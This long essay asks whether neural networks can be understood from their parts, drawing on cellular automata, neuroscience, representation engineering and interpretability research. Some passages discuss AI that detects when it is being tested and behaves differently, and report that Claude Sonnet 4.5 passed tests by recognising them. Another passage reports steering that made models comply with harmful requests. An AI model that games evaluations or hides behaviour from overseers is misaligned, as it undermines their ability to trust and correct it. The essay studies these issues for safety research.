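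Recent weather models complicate the comparison. In 2023, Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network that was trained on about four decades of weather records and not programmed with the equations of motion. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, then uses its output as the next input. It was more accurate than the leading conventional model on about 90% of 1,380 measures, and it produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

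GraphCast's success gives some support to Hendrycks and Hiscott's view that people can predict a complex system without tracing its mechanisms. But people had chosen the grid and the variables, and the weather records came from a physics-based model that filled the gaps between observations. The forecasts also come without explanations, so finding out why GraphCast predicted a storm would require interpreting the model.

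A model can also have a serious flaw that its good forecasts don't reveal. In 2023, Tobias Selz and George Craig made tiny changes to the starting conditions of another learned model, Pangu-Weather, which is accurate on ordinary forecasts. In a physics-based model, such changes grow very quickly at first. In Pangu-Weather they didn't, so anyone who relied on it to study chaos would wrongly conclude that the weather is predictable indefinitely.

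### Computational irreducibility

Chaos limits forecasts because nobody can measure a starting point perfectly. Even with perfect measurements, a system could be hard to predict if it is computationally irreducible, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's term for processes that have no shortcut to their outcome. The Earth's orbit is reducible, since astronomers can calculate where the Earth will be in a million years without working through every day in between. Park expects future AI systems to be irreducible.

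Wolfram's standard examples are cellular automata. The simplest kind is a row of cells, each black or white. At every step, each cell takes a new colour that depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the new colour for each of the eight ways to colour these three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules.

Under rule 110, a white cell turns black if the cell on its right is black, and a black cell stays black unless both its neighbours are black. With a suitable starting row, this rule can simulate any computer program, so there is no general shortcut for predicting it. But it is easy to explain why a particular cell is black, because its colour depends only on three cells in the previous row.

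In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* whether such automata become predictable when people want only coarse information. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks of N, gave each block a single colour, and looked for a new rule for the blocks. Running the original rule for N steps and then summarising had to give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step, whatever the starting row.

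Rule 146 passes this test. Under this rule, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if one neighbour is black and the other two cells are white. The resulting pattern looks random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of three and called a block black only if all its cells were black. They found that a block is black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks are black now.

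Under rule 146, three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row, five from seven, and seven from nine. A stretch of eleven black blocks therefore loses one block at each end every three steps. It shrinks to a single block after 15 steps and is gone after 18, whatever the surrounding cells do.

The details that this summary omits are not negligible. Israeli and Goldenfeld's longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, describes replacing one short segment in the starting row of rule 146 with another. The difference spread through the row without limit, but the history of the blocks stayed the same because both segments counted as white.

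Some summaries also make sense to people. Rule 184 is a simple model of one-lane traffic in which a car moves forward if the cell ahead is empty. Counting the cars in each pair of cells gives a rule for empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse descriptions for 240 of the 256 rules. They didn't know whether they had failed on the other 16 for lack of computing power or for a deeper reason, though in the longer paper they suspect the former. The search can be very large, since there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ ways to assign colours to blocks of seven cells. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, searched faster by abandoning a candidate description as soon as part of it broke the rule. They found 56 new transitions from one of the 256 rules to another, all with blocks of five or six cells.

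These results are less reassuring about irreducible systems than they may seem. As far as Israeli and Goldenfeld knew, rule 110 was the only one of the 256 that anyone had proved irreducible. *Prediction* describes it as becoming relatively simple and predictable after coarse-graining, but the predictable version that Israeli and Goldenfeld found is trivial. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can't appear under rule 110 after the start, so a summary that records only this sequence is blank from then on. Rule 146 has a much more useful summary, but Israeli and Goldenfeld had no proof that the rule is irreducible.

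Their best example is a cellular automaton they constructed, in which each cell contains a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows an easily predictable rule. Someone who wants to predict only the digits can ignore the letters. The automaton is irreducible as a whole, but it divides perfectly into two parts. Irreducibility is therefore no more evidence against decomposition than chaos is.

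Nobody has a formula for finding the right summary, so both teams searched through candidates and checked them against the automaton's rule. If useful summaries of a neural network exist, finding and checking them may also require knowledge of its internal workings.

### Park's argument and Erik's reply

Park applies irreducibility to an AI system together with its surroundings. He draws on the ecologist Brian Beckage and colleagues, who argue that ecosystems are often irreducible because nobody can list in advance which features of a habitat will matter, and because communities of species are complex and can create new kinds of habitat. Park thinks similar factors will probably affect advanced AI systems and the environments they act in. If so, the most efficient way to predict what such a system does is to run it in an exact copy of its environment, even for someone who has its internal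 data.

Park thinks that if the environment is unknown, only coarse models based on sound first principles have a realistic chance of predicting well. His example is Fisher's principle, which explains why most sexually reproducing species have about as many sons as daughters. This prediction is unusually precise, but it covers only one trait.

Park argues by analogy and offers no proof that any AI system is irreducible. His argument also concerns prediction more than explanation. The ecologists he quotes write that people can often take apart and explain a complex ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when this doesn't help them predict its future. Someone who studies why a network gave an answer is also working in hindsight.

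A commenter named Erik agrees that nobody could predict everything an advanced AI will do without running it, but he thinks people could learn important coarse facts from its internals. He compares this to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess. People who roughly know how AlphaZero works can predict that it will win, though not which moves it will make. Erik then imagines a similar program that is one large neural network. If researchers found that it searches through possible moves and prefers positions where it is clearly winning, they could guess, without watching a game, that it plays well.

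Erik applies the same idea to deception. Researchers might find a calculation in an AI that seems to check whether the AI is still being tested, and discover that changing the result makes the AI behave very differently. He calls this example unrealistically optimistic, but says Park's argument doesn't rule it out. He also says that running an AI is a poor way to find out whether it is deceptive, because a deceptive AI might reveal itself only when it had a real chance to do harm.

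Park replied that a researcher would need to be extremely lucky to find such facts quickly, but irreducibility doesn't establish that the work is that hard. How random a system looks is a poor guide to how easily people can summarise it. Rule 146 looks random but has an exact and simple summary, while the 16 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld failed to summarise include rule 154, whose behaviour they class as simple.

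Another commenter, Beth, thought the argument proved too much, since people predict one another quite well from their goals, habits and knowledge. Park agreed and said he had mainly meant that it is hard to identify someone's intentions by examining their brain. He also doubted that a prediction based on internals would be guaranteed to hold in an unfamiliar environment. Another commenter replied that almost no science outside fundamental physics offers such guarantees. Chemists' models often work well in new conditions, while ecologists' models often don't. The commenter thought it was too early to know whether interpretability would be more like chemistry or ecology, and also objected to treating irreducibility as all-or-nothing, because predictability is a matter of degree.

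### Ellen and Landry's impossibility claim

Remmelt Ellen, who edits the writings of the researcher Forrest Landry, thinks Park's claim is too weak. A computer can at least run an irreducible process, but Ellen calls an ecosystem "uncomputable". Random disturbances in an ecosystem feed chaotic processes that create new structures, so nobody could scan its parts and simulate it faithfully. An AI's actions would likewise change the world and therefore the AI's later inputs. Mechanistic interpretability examines only the calculation inside the AI, which Ellen considers a tiny part of what matters.

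Landry argues that every safety method is a feedback process that needs data about the system, a model of it, predictions from the model, a standard to compare them with, a signal when something is wrong, and enough power to correct it. He claims that none of these can ever be complete enough. Ellen concludes that interpretability could help people understand narrow AI but would give the developers of general AI false confidence.

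One reader objected that at least six of Ellen's fourteen reasons apply equally to any computer program with inputs and outputs. Since people can understand some programs, those reasons can't show that understanding a neural network is impossible. Another comment compared the argument to dismissing antibiotics because many infections aren't bacterial.

Landry's six requirements also apply to a thermostat, which keeps a room warm even though it measures the temperature in only one place and has no model of the weather. He could answer that advanced AI requires far more complete information. But he would then have to show how much is enough and why nobody could get it, and in his emails he only asserts this.

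Ellen's position also contains a tension. He allows that people can make some higher-level predictions about an ecosystem's long-term future, and he relies on one himself when he expects advanced AI to destroy the conditions people need to live. If coarse predictions are possible for a whole planet, unpredictable details alone can't rule them out for a network.

Ellen has a stronger reply to Erik, which is that his examples are the easy cases, in which an AI explicitly represents a deception or a harmful aim. Harm might instead arise from many small effects on the world, none of which the AI represents. *Barriers to mechanistic interpretability for AGI safety* makes a similar point about AI systems that learn as they go and store much of their thinking externally, for example in notes. Reasoning about such a system also requires a model of its environment. This limits what people could learn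 from a complete account of a network, but it doesn't show that such an account is impossible.

### One word and a thousand words

In their longer paper, Israeli and Goldenfeld define irreducibility by what happens to a process as the number of steps grows without limit. A language model produces each token in a single forward pass, which goes through its layers once and then stops, in Chinchilla's case after 80 rounds of attention and MLP calculations. A forward pass therefore can't be irreducible in that sense. There may still be no quicker way to get its exact output, but that doesn't make the pass hard to explain, as the Petra Novak example shows.

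A forward pass can be very sensitive to small changes in its input. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and others changed only the formatting of prompts, such as spacing and punctuation, and found that the accuracy of the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 differed by up to 76 percentage points. That result was extreme, and the model is now old. A model may also react strongly to one small change and hardly at all to another of the same size, so this sensitivity isn't quite chaos, in which nearly every small error keeps growing.

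Long texts are different because the model reads the tokens it has already written before choosing the next one. To write 1,000 tokens, Chinchilla runs 80,000 layers in sequence. Theorists have proved that a transformer with unlimited room to write down its intermediate work could simulate any computer, so generating long texts could in principle be irreducible.

But choosing tokens also removes many small errors. Suppose a model always picks the token with the highest score, and the top two scores are 12 and 9. An error of 0.01 doesn't change the text. If the scores are 9.001 and 9.000, the same error can change the chosen token, and all the text after it may then be different.

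Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab measured this in September 2025. They asked a Qwen model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the highest-scoring token. In theory all the answers should have been identical, but the model gave 80 different ones. The server had processed the requests in groups of different sizes, which changed the order of some additions and therefore how the computer rounded the results. When the team fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. Potts's description of networks as deterministic therefore needs a small qualification.

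The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of the city. Someone who knew what the model had stored about Feynman could have predicted the content of this sentence without being able to predict its wording.

A small difference in wording can matter more when the model is an agent. If a rounding error causes two runs to issue different commands, the computer the agent is working on will respond differently, and the runs may never converge again. Park's argument is strongest here, because the agent's next input depends on things that aren't in the network's file.

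## The comparison with biology and brains

Park considers biological systems the best available comparison for large networks. Critics like him cite brains and ecosystems because these systems are hard to explain from their parts. Park supports the comparison by quoting the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who wrote that machine learning has "the elegance of biology, not the elegance of math or physics". But Olah draws the opposite conclusion, because he thinks evolved things reward patient study despite their intricacy. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he compares people in his field to early anatomists dissecting an unfamiliar organism, who found rich structure long before anyone had a theory of it.

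### Structure that nobody designed

The reviewer in *Book Review*, a post about the textbook *Design Principles of Biological Circuits*, no longer believes that the internal connections of cells and deep neural networks are a hopeless tangle, though one might expect a tangle in cells because nobody designed them to be understood.

The textbook describes motifs, small patterns of connection that recur among genes far more often than they would by chance. In one of them, gene X switches on gene Y, and gene Z switches on only when X and Y are both active. Suppose Y takes ten minutes to build up. If X is active for only two minutes, it stops too soon to affect Z, but if X stays active for half an hour, Z switches on after ten minutes. The motif therefore filters out brief signals. Evolution produced it, and a person can understand it in a minute.

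Olah reports motifs in image-recognition networks too, including one that makes some circuits up to 50 times simpler to describe. He also notes that the same features repeatedly form in separately trained networks, much as bats and dolphins evolved echolocation independently. But he calls his analogies speculative and warns that the usual methods for finding motifs assume sparse connections, which ordinary neural networks don't have.

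Biologists can also collect facts faster than they can understand them. *Interpretability through two lenses*, an essay by a supporter of more physics-like theories, argues that research on features and circuits adds complexity because auxiliary networks produce millions of features that somebody then has to interpret. A commenter replied that the dangerous failures may be in the messy details.

### Lazebnik's radio

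Biologists had made a similar complaint about their own field. Yuri Lazebnik studied apoptosis, the process by which cells kill themselves, at a time when about 10,000 papers on it appeared each year. Models that had seemed complete were failing, and he began to suspect that the problem was how biologists work. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), he tested their approach on a problem with a known solution by imagining how they would repair a transistor radio with about a hundred components.

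The biologists would buy many identical radios, sort the components by shape and colour, and remove them one at a time. One researcher would find a wire whose removal stops the music, trace it to an extendable metal rod, and name the rod the Most Important Component. A rival would find that some radios need a graphite object instead. The rod and the graphite object are presumably aerials for different wavebands, and the dispute would last until someone discovered a switch that determines which of the two matters. By the end, the biologists could replace a visibly burnt-out component but could not repair a radio whose components were merely out of tune, as any trained repairman could.

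Lazebnik blames the lack of a formal language. Biologists draw a favourite protein with arrows to everything else, whereas an engineer's circuit diagram uses standard symbols and gives quantities. He rejects the excuse that cells are too complex to describe formally. He argues that a method that works badly on a simple system is unlikely to work better on a complex one, and that things seem less complex once people understand them.

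His diagnosis only partly carries over to neural networks. A network's file is already a complete, quantitative circuit diagram, but it hasn't made the network understandable. The repairman also knows what an amplifier is and can recognise one in an unfamiliar radio, whereas interpretability researchers have few such concepts, such as the induction head. Radios contain amplifiers because engineers put them there, so looking for standard parts in a network will help only if training tends to produce them.

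### The Donkey Kong transistor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) carried out a real version of Lazebnik's thought experiment by applying the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Atari video game system. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, so every transistor could be simulated. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

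To mimic brain lesions, they forced one transistor at a time to stay on and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of damaging one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so the chip has no Donkey Kong transistors, though a neuroscientist might conclude from the second row that it does.

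Suppose one game adds 5 and 2 while starting up, and another adds 5 and 3. In binary, the first sum (101 + 010 = 111) requires no carrying from one column to the next, but the second (101 + 011 = 1000) does. If damage to a transistor prevents carrying, only the second game fails. A researcher could then mistake the transistor for a part of that game, although its function is arithmetic.

Other methods misled in similar ways. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen without being directly involved in setting it. When Jonas and Kording reduced the whole chip's activity to six patterns, some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them did not reveal how the chip computes. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models,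 Part II*, make the same point about probes. If block letters spelling a word are thrown into a pond, a sensitive instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the word plays no role in how the pond behaves.

A microprocessor divides very cleanly into parts. Its transistors form logic gates, the gates form adders, and the adders belong to a unit that does arithmetic. Lesioning the chip failed to reveal this structure, so the failure of a similar method on a neural network doesn't prove that the network can't be divided into parts. Jonas and Kording blame the methods, and write that neuroscientists would fail to understand a microprocessor "given the approaches they are currently taking".

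A method's failure on a network is stronger evidence that the network is indivisible if the method rarely fails on divisible systems. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a network is indivisible, and uses a method that always fails on indivisible systems. If the method also fails on 90% of divisible systems, one failure raises the probability of indivisibility only to 53%. If it fails on 20% of them, the probability rises to 83%. Hendrycks and Hiscott's list of disappointments would be stronger evidence if researchers had first shown that the same methods work on divisible systems of similar difficulty.

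The microprocessor experiment should also worry optimists, because the lesions produced a tidy, plausible result that was wrong. Someone who ablates parts of a language model could likewise label an attention head a "French grammar head" when it does something more general.

Jonas and Kording suggest several remedies, such as controlling exactly which code the chip is running, so that a lesion affects only one kind of computation. They also think it would have helped to know that processors contain adders and to look for one. Interpretability researchers can often use the first remedy. Wang and colleagues used it when they tested GPT-2 small on sentences that differed only in their names, but Aghzal and colleagues could not find comparable pairs for a web-browsing agent. Grace Lindsay has since proposed testing neuroscientists' methods on neural networks, in *Testing the Tools of Systems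 Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022).

### A worm and a fly

Biologists have a complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, or 385 in males. John White and his colleagues published the full set of connections between the 302 neurons in 1986, the first for any animal (Emmons, 2015, *The beginning of connectomics*). Almost four decades later, Emmons (2024) wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown.

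The wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans shows where neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another, and often not even whether it excites or inhibits it. A circuit with only 20 connections has about a million possible combinations of excitation and inhibition. This makes the worm weaker evidence for the critics than it seems, even though it has only 302 neurons and biologists have studied them for a long time.

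Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, directly measured how the worm's neurons affect one another. They activated neurons with light and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals differed from predictions based on the worm's anatomy, partly because its neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of these "wireless" links and reports that they are dense.

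The worm therefore mainly shows that a wiring diagram is not enough. A neural network's file doesn't have the same gaps, because it contains the sign and strength of every connection, and the network has no chemicals that could bypass them. Even the worm's nervous system may divide into parts. Emmons's analysis of its wiring found ten groups of neurons that roughly correspond to broad categories of behaviour.

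Researchers have had more success with the fruit fly. By the time its wiring diagram became available, they could estimate from microscope images which chemical each neuron releases. In 2024, Philip Shiu and others used the diagram and these estimates to simulate a fly's central brain, with more than 125,000 neurons. Each simulated neuron follows the same simple rule, adding up its inputs and firing if the total is high enough. The number of synapses between two neurons sets the strength of their connection, and the chemical determines whether it excites or inhibits.

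When Shiu and his colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which ones a fly needs to begin feeding. It also predicted which neurons would move the fly's feeding muscles, and the team confirmed this by activating neurons in live flies. In another 2024 study, Janne Lappalainen and others built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown connection strengths so that it could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

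Feeding and motion detection are relatively easy to explain because both involve fairly direct routes from the senses. Still, researchers identified particular circuits in a densely connected brain and correctly predicted what activating parts of them would do. The fly is therefore a counterexample to the broad claim that brains can't be explained from their parts, although most of what a fly does remains unexplained.

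### The Human Brain Project

Park calls the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that began in 2013, a "cautionary tale" for interpretability. Its founder, Henry Markram, wanted to simulate a human brain on a computer. Park says the project failed because computational irreducibility put a hard limit on what it could achieve.

The history gives little support to this explanation. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. According to a *Guardian* report that Park himself quotes, the main complaints were that Markram had sidelined the scientists who study thought and behaviour, and that a large simulation was premature. In 2015, an official mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. It found that the project's leaders and the European Commission had raised unrealistic expectations, and it recommended changes to how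 the project was run. The project then concentrated more on databases and computing tools for neuroscientists.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a human brain. Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* that it had cost about €600 million. The $1.6 billion Park mentions was the original plan. Naddaf also listed the project's achievements, including detailed maps of at least 200 brain regions. "Crash and burn" fairly describes what happened to Markram's original goal, but not the whole project.

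Irreducibility would also be an odd explanation for this failure, because it rules out only shortcuts, and a simulation doesn't need one. Someone with the right data and a large enough computer could still simulate an irreducible brain. A shortage of data is a likelier obstacle. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, write that this shortage still severely limits brain models, and that no one can yet reliably infer what neurons do from their structure.

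Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes. Anyone who has a neural network's file can already run a perfect emulation of it. The Human Brain Project never obtained an emulation of the brain, so we can infer little from that failure about what interpretability researchers can do once they have one. But the simulated microprocessor showed that having a perfect copy of a system isn't enough to explain how it works.

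### What complete access changes

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Olah lists reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. Like Barez and colleagues, he mentions that neural networks are easy to observe and intervene on. He adds that researchers everywhere can study identical copies of a network, so when one person identifies a neuron as a car detector, others can study the same neuron. In an animal, researchers lose track of the neuron once the recording probe comes out.

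Some of the difficulties of neuroscience disappear as a result, but others don't:

| Difficulty | In an animal's brain | In a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the strength of each connection | Mostly unsolved | The file lists it |
| Recording every unit at once | Nobody has done it at full resolution | Routine |
| Repeating an experiment exactly | The animal changes | Researchers reload the file |
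| Choosing useful parts | Unsolved | Unsolved |
| Allowing for parts that compensate | Necessary | Necessary |
| Checking every possible situation | Impossible | Impossible |

Full access to a neural network's internals removes the difficulties of measurement and makes ideas about how the network works much quicker to test. It doesn't shorten the explanation or separate functions that share neurons. In *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli asked what it would mean to understand an artificial network even when researchers know every connection, the activity of every neuron, the learning rule and the entire training history.

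One possible answer comes from Lazebnik's radio. As Jonas and Kording explain it, a person understands part of a system if they can describe it so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. Olah points to a similar case from 2021, when Nick Cammarata and others rewrote from scratch a large part of an image network, the part that detects curves, and inserted their version into the original. No neuroscientist could do this so easily with a brain. But the researchers' success with one visual task doesn't show that anyone could rewrite the rest of the network, let alone a large language model.

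Researchers can also save copies of a network throughout training, which has helped them study grokking, in which a network that has long relied on memorised examples suddenly learns to handle new ones. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how the network usually becomes simpler at this point, as if it had replaced a long list with a rule. The paper nevertheless calls interpretability "pre-paradigmatic", since researchers have many intriguing results but no agreed framework.

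Olah told neuroscientists at a 2026 conference that if people can't understand language models, they probably can't understand the brain either, according to an attendee's account in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026). If the brain is the harder system to understand, as he implies, critics can't infer from slow progress on it that people will fail to understand language models.

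### Explaining the recipe instead

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, were less hopeful about explaining trained networks. They agreed that networks are far easier to study than brains, but pointed out that even complete access had not given anyone a good understanding of how a large trained network works. They proposed explaining a network through its architecture, training objective and learning rule. A programmer can specify these for object recognition in under 100 lines of code, while the resulting network has millions of weights.

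Proponents of complex-systems arguments argue that a neural network's weights may have no short description, because most of the information in them comes from the world. Three rules are enough to play noughts and crosses without ever losing, although there are 255,168 possible games. No one has found a similar set of rules for Go, and any short list leaves out much that would help a player. People likewise know many unrelated facts about balloons that don't follow from any general principle, such as that clowns often hold them.

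Lillicrap and Kording think the same is true of brains. Human DNA contains at most six billion bits of information, while the brain has around 100 trillion connections, or roughly 17,000 for every bit. The genes therefore can't specify each connection, and much of the detail must come from development and experience. They think neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work rather than how it works. They allow that some tasks are simple enough for a short account of the finished system, such as the reflex that keeps vision steady by turning the eyes against the movement of the head.

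The recipe explains a lot about networks in general. Engineers can use it to build one and to predict what will probably happen if they change the objective or add layers. Lappalainen's fly model also shows that an objective can help fill in details missing from a wiring diagram.

But the recipe explains little about what a particular network has learned. For instance, Zhao and colleagues used the same recipe to train transformers of the same size to add long numbers, and some succeeded while others mostly failed. The recipe can't explain this difference, so someone would have to examine the networks themselves to find out what the successful ones do differently.

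## Studying networks from higher levels

Hendrycks and Hiscott, unlike Lillicrap and Kording, would still look inside the trained network, but from the top down. In AI Frontiers, they quote the physicist Murray Gell-Mann's advice to "operate at the level of most invariances", meaning the level at which the same rules hold in the most cases. They think that for neural networks this is the level of representation engineering, an approach Hendrycks helped develop that works with patterns of activity across many neurons.

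### From two prompts to a direction

In its simplest form, representation engineering works as follows:

1. Researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. One might tell the model to answer as an honest person would, and the other as a dishonest person would.
2. They run the model on all the prompts and record its activations, h, at one layer.
3. They subtract the average for the dishonest prompts from the average for the honest ones, which gives a direction, v.
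4. To read the direction in a new text, they multiply each activation by the matching number in v and add up the products. A high total means that the activations resemble those for honest prompts.
5. To steer the model, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model is running:

h(new) = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards honesty and a negative one pushes it away.

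Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for honest prompts and (1, 2) for dishonest ones. The direction v is the difference, (2, −1). The honest average has a total of 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the dishonest one 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. A new text with activations (3, 2) has a total of 4, so it looks fairly honest. Adding half of v to the dishonest average moves it to (2, 1.5), halfway to the honest one.

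The example also shows how side effects arise. If the second number tracks how formal a text is, then the dishonest prompts were slightly more formal than the honest ones, and steering towards honesty will also make the model less formal. Researchers can use many varied pairs to avoid this, but they can't balance properties they haven't thought of.

Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced the name "representation engineering" in October 2023. Their best-known result was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, where steering raised the accuracy of a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 model from 35.9% to 54.0%. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that researchers have since used such methods to make models forget dangerous knowledge, resist adversarial attacks and change their values.

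### Steering compared with asking

Instead of steering a model, one can prompt it for what one wants. In January 2025, Zhengxuan Wu, Potts and others compared the two approaches in a benchmark called AxBench, using two small Gemma models. The models had to follow ordinary instructions while working a given concept into their answers. Prompting scored about 0.9 out of 2 on average, while directions computed by subtracting averages scored about 0.2 and SAEs slightly less. Although these directions steered the two models poorly, they were among the best methods for detecting whether a concept was present.

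Later in 2025, some of the same researchers found a better way to train steering directions, which narrowed the gap with prompting. The new directions also had an advantage over prompting for keeping a concept out of the model's answers. Users could write prompts that got the model to ignore a written instruction, but the steering withstood these attacks.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), an essay about the work of Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, describes another case where asking the model is of little use. Anthropic's tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction for test awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had computed the direction from a single pair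 of prompts, and SAEs did no better than this method.

Steering can also have unintended effects. Daniel Tan and others reported in 2024 that a steering direction that worked on average could push many individual answers the wrong way. In September 2025, Korznikov and others found that adding even a random direction made some models comply with harmful requests they normally refused. Part of the 8% could therefore be a side effect of the steering. Nanda calls this a core difficulty of such experiments.

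### Is an honesty direction a part?

An honesty direction is a feature in the usual sense. It differs from an SAE's features mainly because researchers chose the concept first and then looked for its direction. Representation engineers also don't need to know which components produce or use the direction, and they don't claim to list every feature in the network.

This helps them avoid step 3 of the critics' argument, because an account that was never meant to be complete can be short. But edge cases are still a problem. A direction averaged over a few hundred prompts is a very compressed description of honesty, and like any short description it can fail on unusual inputs, as the direction for Aghzal and colleagues' web agent did in a new format.

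Step 2 is more awkward for supporters of representation engineering, because adding αv and expecting the rest of the model's behaviour to stay normal assumes that honesty can change without disturbing much else. If everything in a network interacted strongly with everything else, this would rarely work. Steering that works without side effects is therefore evidence that networks have fairly separate parts, while side effects are evidence of entanglement. Hendrycks and Hiscott can consistently say that neurons and circuits are the wrong parts to look for, but it is harder for them to recommend steering and also hold that networks have no separable parts.

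Hendrycks and Hiscott suggest that Amodei's "MRI for AI" fits their approach better than his. An MRI scan can show which areas of the brain are associated with a task, but it can't trace a thought neuron by neuron. The comparison is fair, and it also shows a limit of their approach. A researcher who finds that an honesty direction is active still doesn't know why it is active, or whether the model would be honest without it.

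### Laws of learning

Some researchers look for summary variables that describe training as a whole. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Jamie Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) predict a physics-like theory called "learning mechanics". They agree with the critics that the main obstacle is complexity rather than lack of access, but they think it hides regularities, much as the motion of countless molecules hides the gas laws.

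Part of their evidence is that people can solve some simplified networks exactly. Take a network with two weights, a and b, that multiplies its input by a × b. Training has to bring this product, s, up to a target, S. If the weights start out small and equal, and training proceeds in tiny steps, then

change in s per unit of time = 2s(S − s)

The product grows slowly at first, speeds up, and slows down again near the target. Starting at 0.001, it gets halfway to a target of 1 in 3.45 units of time, and halfway to a target of 3 in only 1.33. Larger networks without nonlinear functions can behave like many copies of this one, each learning a different pattern in the data. They learn the strongest patterns first, and each pattern seems to appear suddenly even though a smooth equation predicts when it will.

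Simon and colleagues also point to scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size, data and computing power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1.7 of the error is unavoidable and the rest halves with each tenfold increase in model size. If a small model has an error of 2.1, engineers can predict an error of 1.9 for a model ten times as large and 1.8 for one a hundred times as large, before training either and without knowing anything about their circuits.

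The same law doesn't predict whether a particular model can name the capital of Mongolia. Simon and colleagues accept this limit, and compare a theory that described everything to a map as large as the world. They prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, and they expect the theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks. They want learning mechanics and interpretability to help each other, with learning mechanics as the physics of deep learning and interpretability as its biology, rather than one replacing the other.

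Some physicists consider individual weights too irregular to reason about and the overall error too coarse, so they are looking for quantities in between, such as statistics that track how groups of features form during training. They also build artificial datasets with a known hierarchy of features to check whether an interpretability method recovers it, much as Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on activations with known features. So far, most of this work is on simplified models.

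### A shared workspace

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic researchers in July 2026, describes a possible set of summary variables inside a large language model. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that most of the brain's processing is specialised and unconscious, but a small amount of information enters a shared workspace that many processes can use. The researchers looked for something that plays a similar role in Claude, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

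Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from small changes to the residual stream. For each layer, they calculated how such a change at one position affects the final layer at that position and later ones. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts, which gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. They then read the activations h at that layer as

word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the activations, W is the model's table for converting final activations into token scores, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. Each token gets a direction that makes the model more likely to output it, either immediately or later. The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular text. J-space is the researchers' name for whatever can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25.

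When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" showed up in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept 70% of the time. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent, as if several processes were reading the same variable.

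Another experiment comes close to testing whether these variables "screen off" the details, as Krakauer and colleagues require of emergence. The researchers used a different method to find a direction for each unspoken concept, then split it into a part inside the J-space, which contained only about 10–15% of the direction's variance, and a remainder. They swapped each part separately in 90 questions.

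| What the researchers swapped | Answers that changed to match |
|---|---|
| The J-space part | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the concept's J-space part held fixed | 6% |

Once the J-space part is fixed, the rest has little effect on the answer. For these questions, a few words summarise most of what matters about the concept, though they account for little of the activity.

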